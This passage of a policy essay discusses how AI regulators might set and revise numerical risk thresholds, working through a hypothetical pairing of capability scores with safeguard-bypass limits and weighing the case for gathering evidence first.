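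In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, cover a wider range of harms, proposing thresholds for selected risks in eight categories, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. They advise policymakers to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds because data is scarce and capabilities change fast. This is sensible advice for a company deciding when to be cautious, but a regulator enforcing a threshold against an unwilling developer would need to show that the threshold justified the cost of complying, as OSHA had to with benzene.

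The most complete scheme is in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which turns a risk tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds. One threshold in each pair is for a key risk indicator, a proxy for danger such as a model's score on a set of tasks. The other is for a key control indicator, a proxy for how well the safeguards work. Whenever a model reaches a risk threshold, its safeguards must reach the matching control threshold. If they cannot, the developer must pause development until they do. The risk indicator thus serves as a trigger and the control indicator as a pass mark. Stelling and colleagues found that company frameworks almost entirely lack such pass marks.

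### One pair of indicators, worked through

Campos and colleagues give an example of a tolerance: no more than a 10 per cent chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The remaining values here are invented. Suppose experts expect 20 serious attempts a year by groups that try to use the model. Let u be the amount by which the model's full help would raise an attempt's chance of success, and b the share of groups that get this help despite the safeguards. If the attempts are independent, the tolerance requires

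1 − (1 − b × u)²⁰ ≤ 0.10,

which means that b × u can be at most about 0.00525. The regulator then needs a set of hacking tasks that shows how large u is. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts to find out which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chances by, say, 10 percentage points. The results might look like this.

| Model's score on the tasks (risk indicator) | Estimated rise in an attempt's chance of success (u) | Largest share of groups that may get past the safeguards (control threshold for b) |
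|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 0.5 points | No limit needed |
| 20% to 50% | 2 points | 26% |
| 50% to 80% | 10 points | 5.3% |
| Above 80% | 50 points | 1.1% |

A model that scores 65 per cent falls in the third row of the table. If 8 out of 100 expert teams get past its safeguards, it fails. Each team has several weeks to try, because real attackers can also keep trying. The regulator would not have to prove that a failing model was dangerous, because it would have decided how scores and safeguards relate to danger when it wrote the table.

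The control threshold depends on uncertain assumptions. If there were 200 attempts a year instead of 20, the limit in the third row would fall from 5.3 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Nobody can observe the number of attempts directly, and it would change if another developer released a similar model. The tolerance may also have to be shared. If society will accept at most 10 per cent from all AI developers together, five similar developers would get about 2.1 per cent each, and the third-row limit would be roughly 1.1 per cent. A developer contesting an order could challenge these assumptions even if it accepted the test results. This supports Koessler and colleagues' preference for keeping risk estimates in the background.

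Still, writing the assumptions down has an advantage. Every developer that releases a model already accepts some level of risk, and Campos and colleagues point out that most outsiders cannot see it. Their example would also make people ask whether the tolerance is reasonable. A 10 per cent chance each year adds up to about 65 per cent over ten years, while the US aviation regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

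### The case for gathering evidence first

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. The report supports trusting companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies would then verify what the companies say, and legislators would use the evidence to write better rules.

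Singer and colleagues write about policies in general, but their concern applies strongly to numerical limits. A legislator who adopted the table of paired indicators today would be relying on a guess about how many groups will attack, and on a set of tasks that new models may soon find easy. If the resulting limit were too lenient, developers that met it could cite their pass in court, and companies that had spent money on meeting it would have reason to oppose a different test. SB 53 illustrates the risk, since in the state's view its reporting threshold did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion.

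Waiting for evidence is also riskier when the potential harm is greater. The argument for waiting is strongest if early failures are small enough to learn from, as the Hugging Face intrusion was. It also depends on companies disclosing what goes wrong, and developers have kept many such incidents to themselves. In the meantime, Singer and colleagues want California to make sure that the government hears about serious incidents, build up its capacity to evaluate models and prepare for self-improving AI.

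### Setting a number and revising it on a schedule

Supporters of early thresholds can answer that a number need not be permanent. The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law, and Becker's bill would require a review of its limits every quarter. Europe's road test for cars had a monitoring period before the first road limit took effect, so regulators had some results to work from. An AI regulator could similarly require every developer to run the same hidden test of its safeguards and report the results for a year, then use those results to choose the first limit. The reports would provide the evidence that Singer and colleagues want, in a form that is comparable across companies.

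The same approach would be less useful for limits on dangerous capabilities, because a regulator could not tell from a year of scores how much harm a model with a given score could enable.

Frequent revision also brings back some of the problems that a fixed number should solve. If an agency can change a limit every three months, companies can lobby it every three months, and they may expect it to relax the limit when compliance becomes expensive. Kydland and Prescott warned about this situation. A statute could reduce the temptation by making limits easier to tighten than to loosen, for instance by requiring published reasons and a delay before any relaxation. Developers would also need fair notice, so a new value should apply only to what they do after the regulator announces it.

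A promise to set the number later is even weaker. The Federal Reserve, for example, has not finished its early-intervention standards for large bank holding companies. A law that postpones an AI safety limit would therefore be better with a provisional value that takes effect automatically if the regulator misses its deadline.
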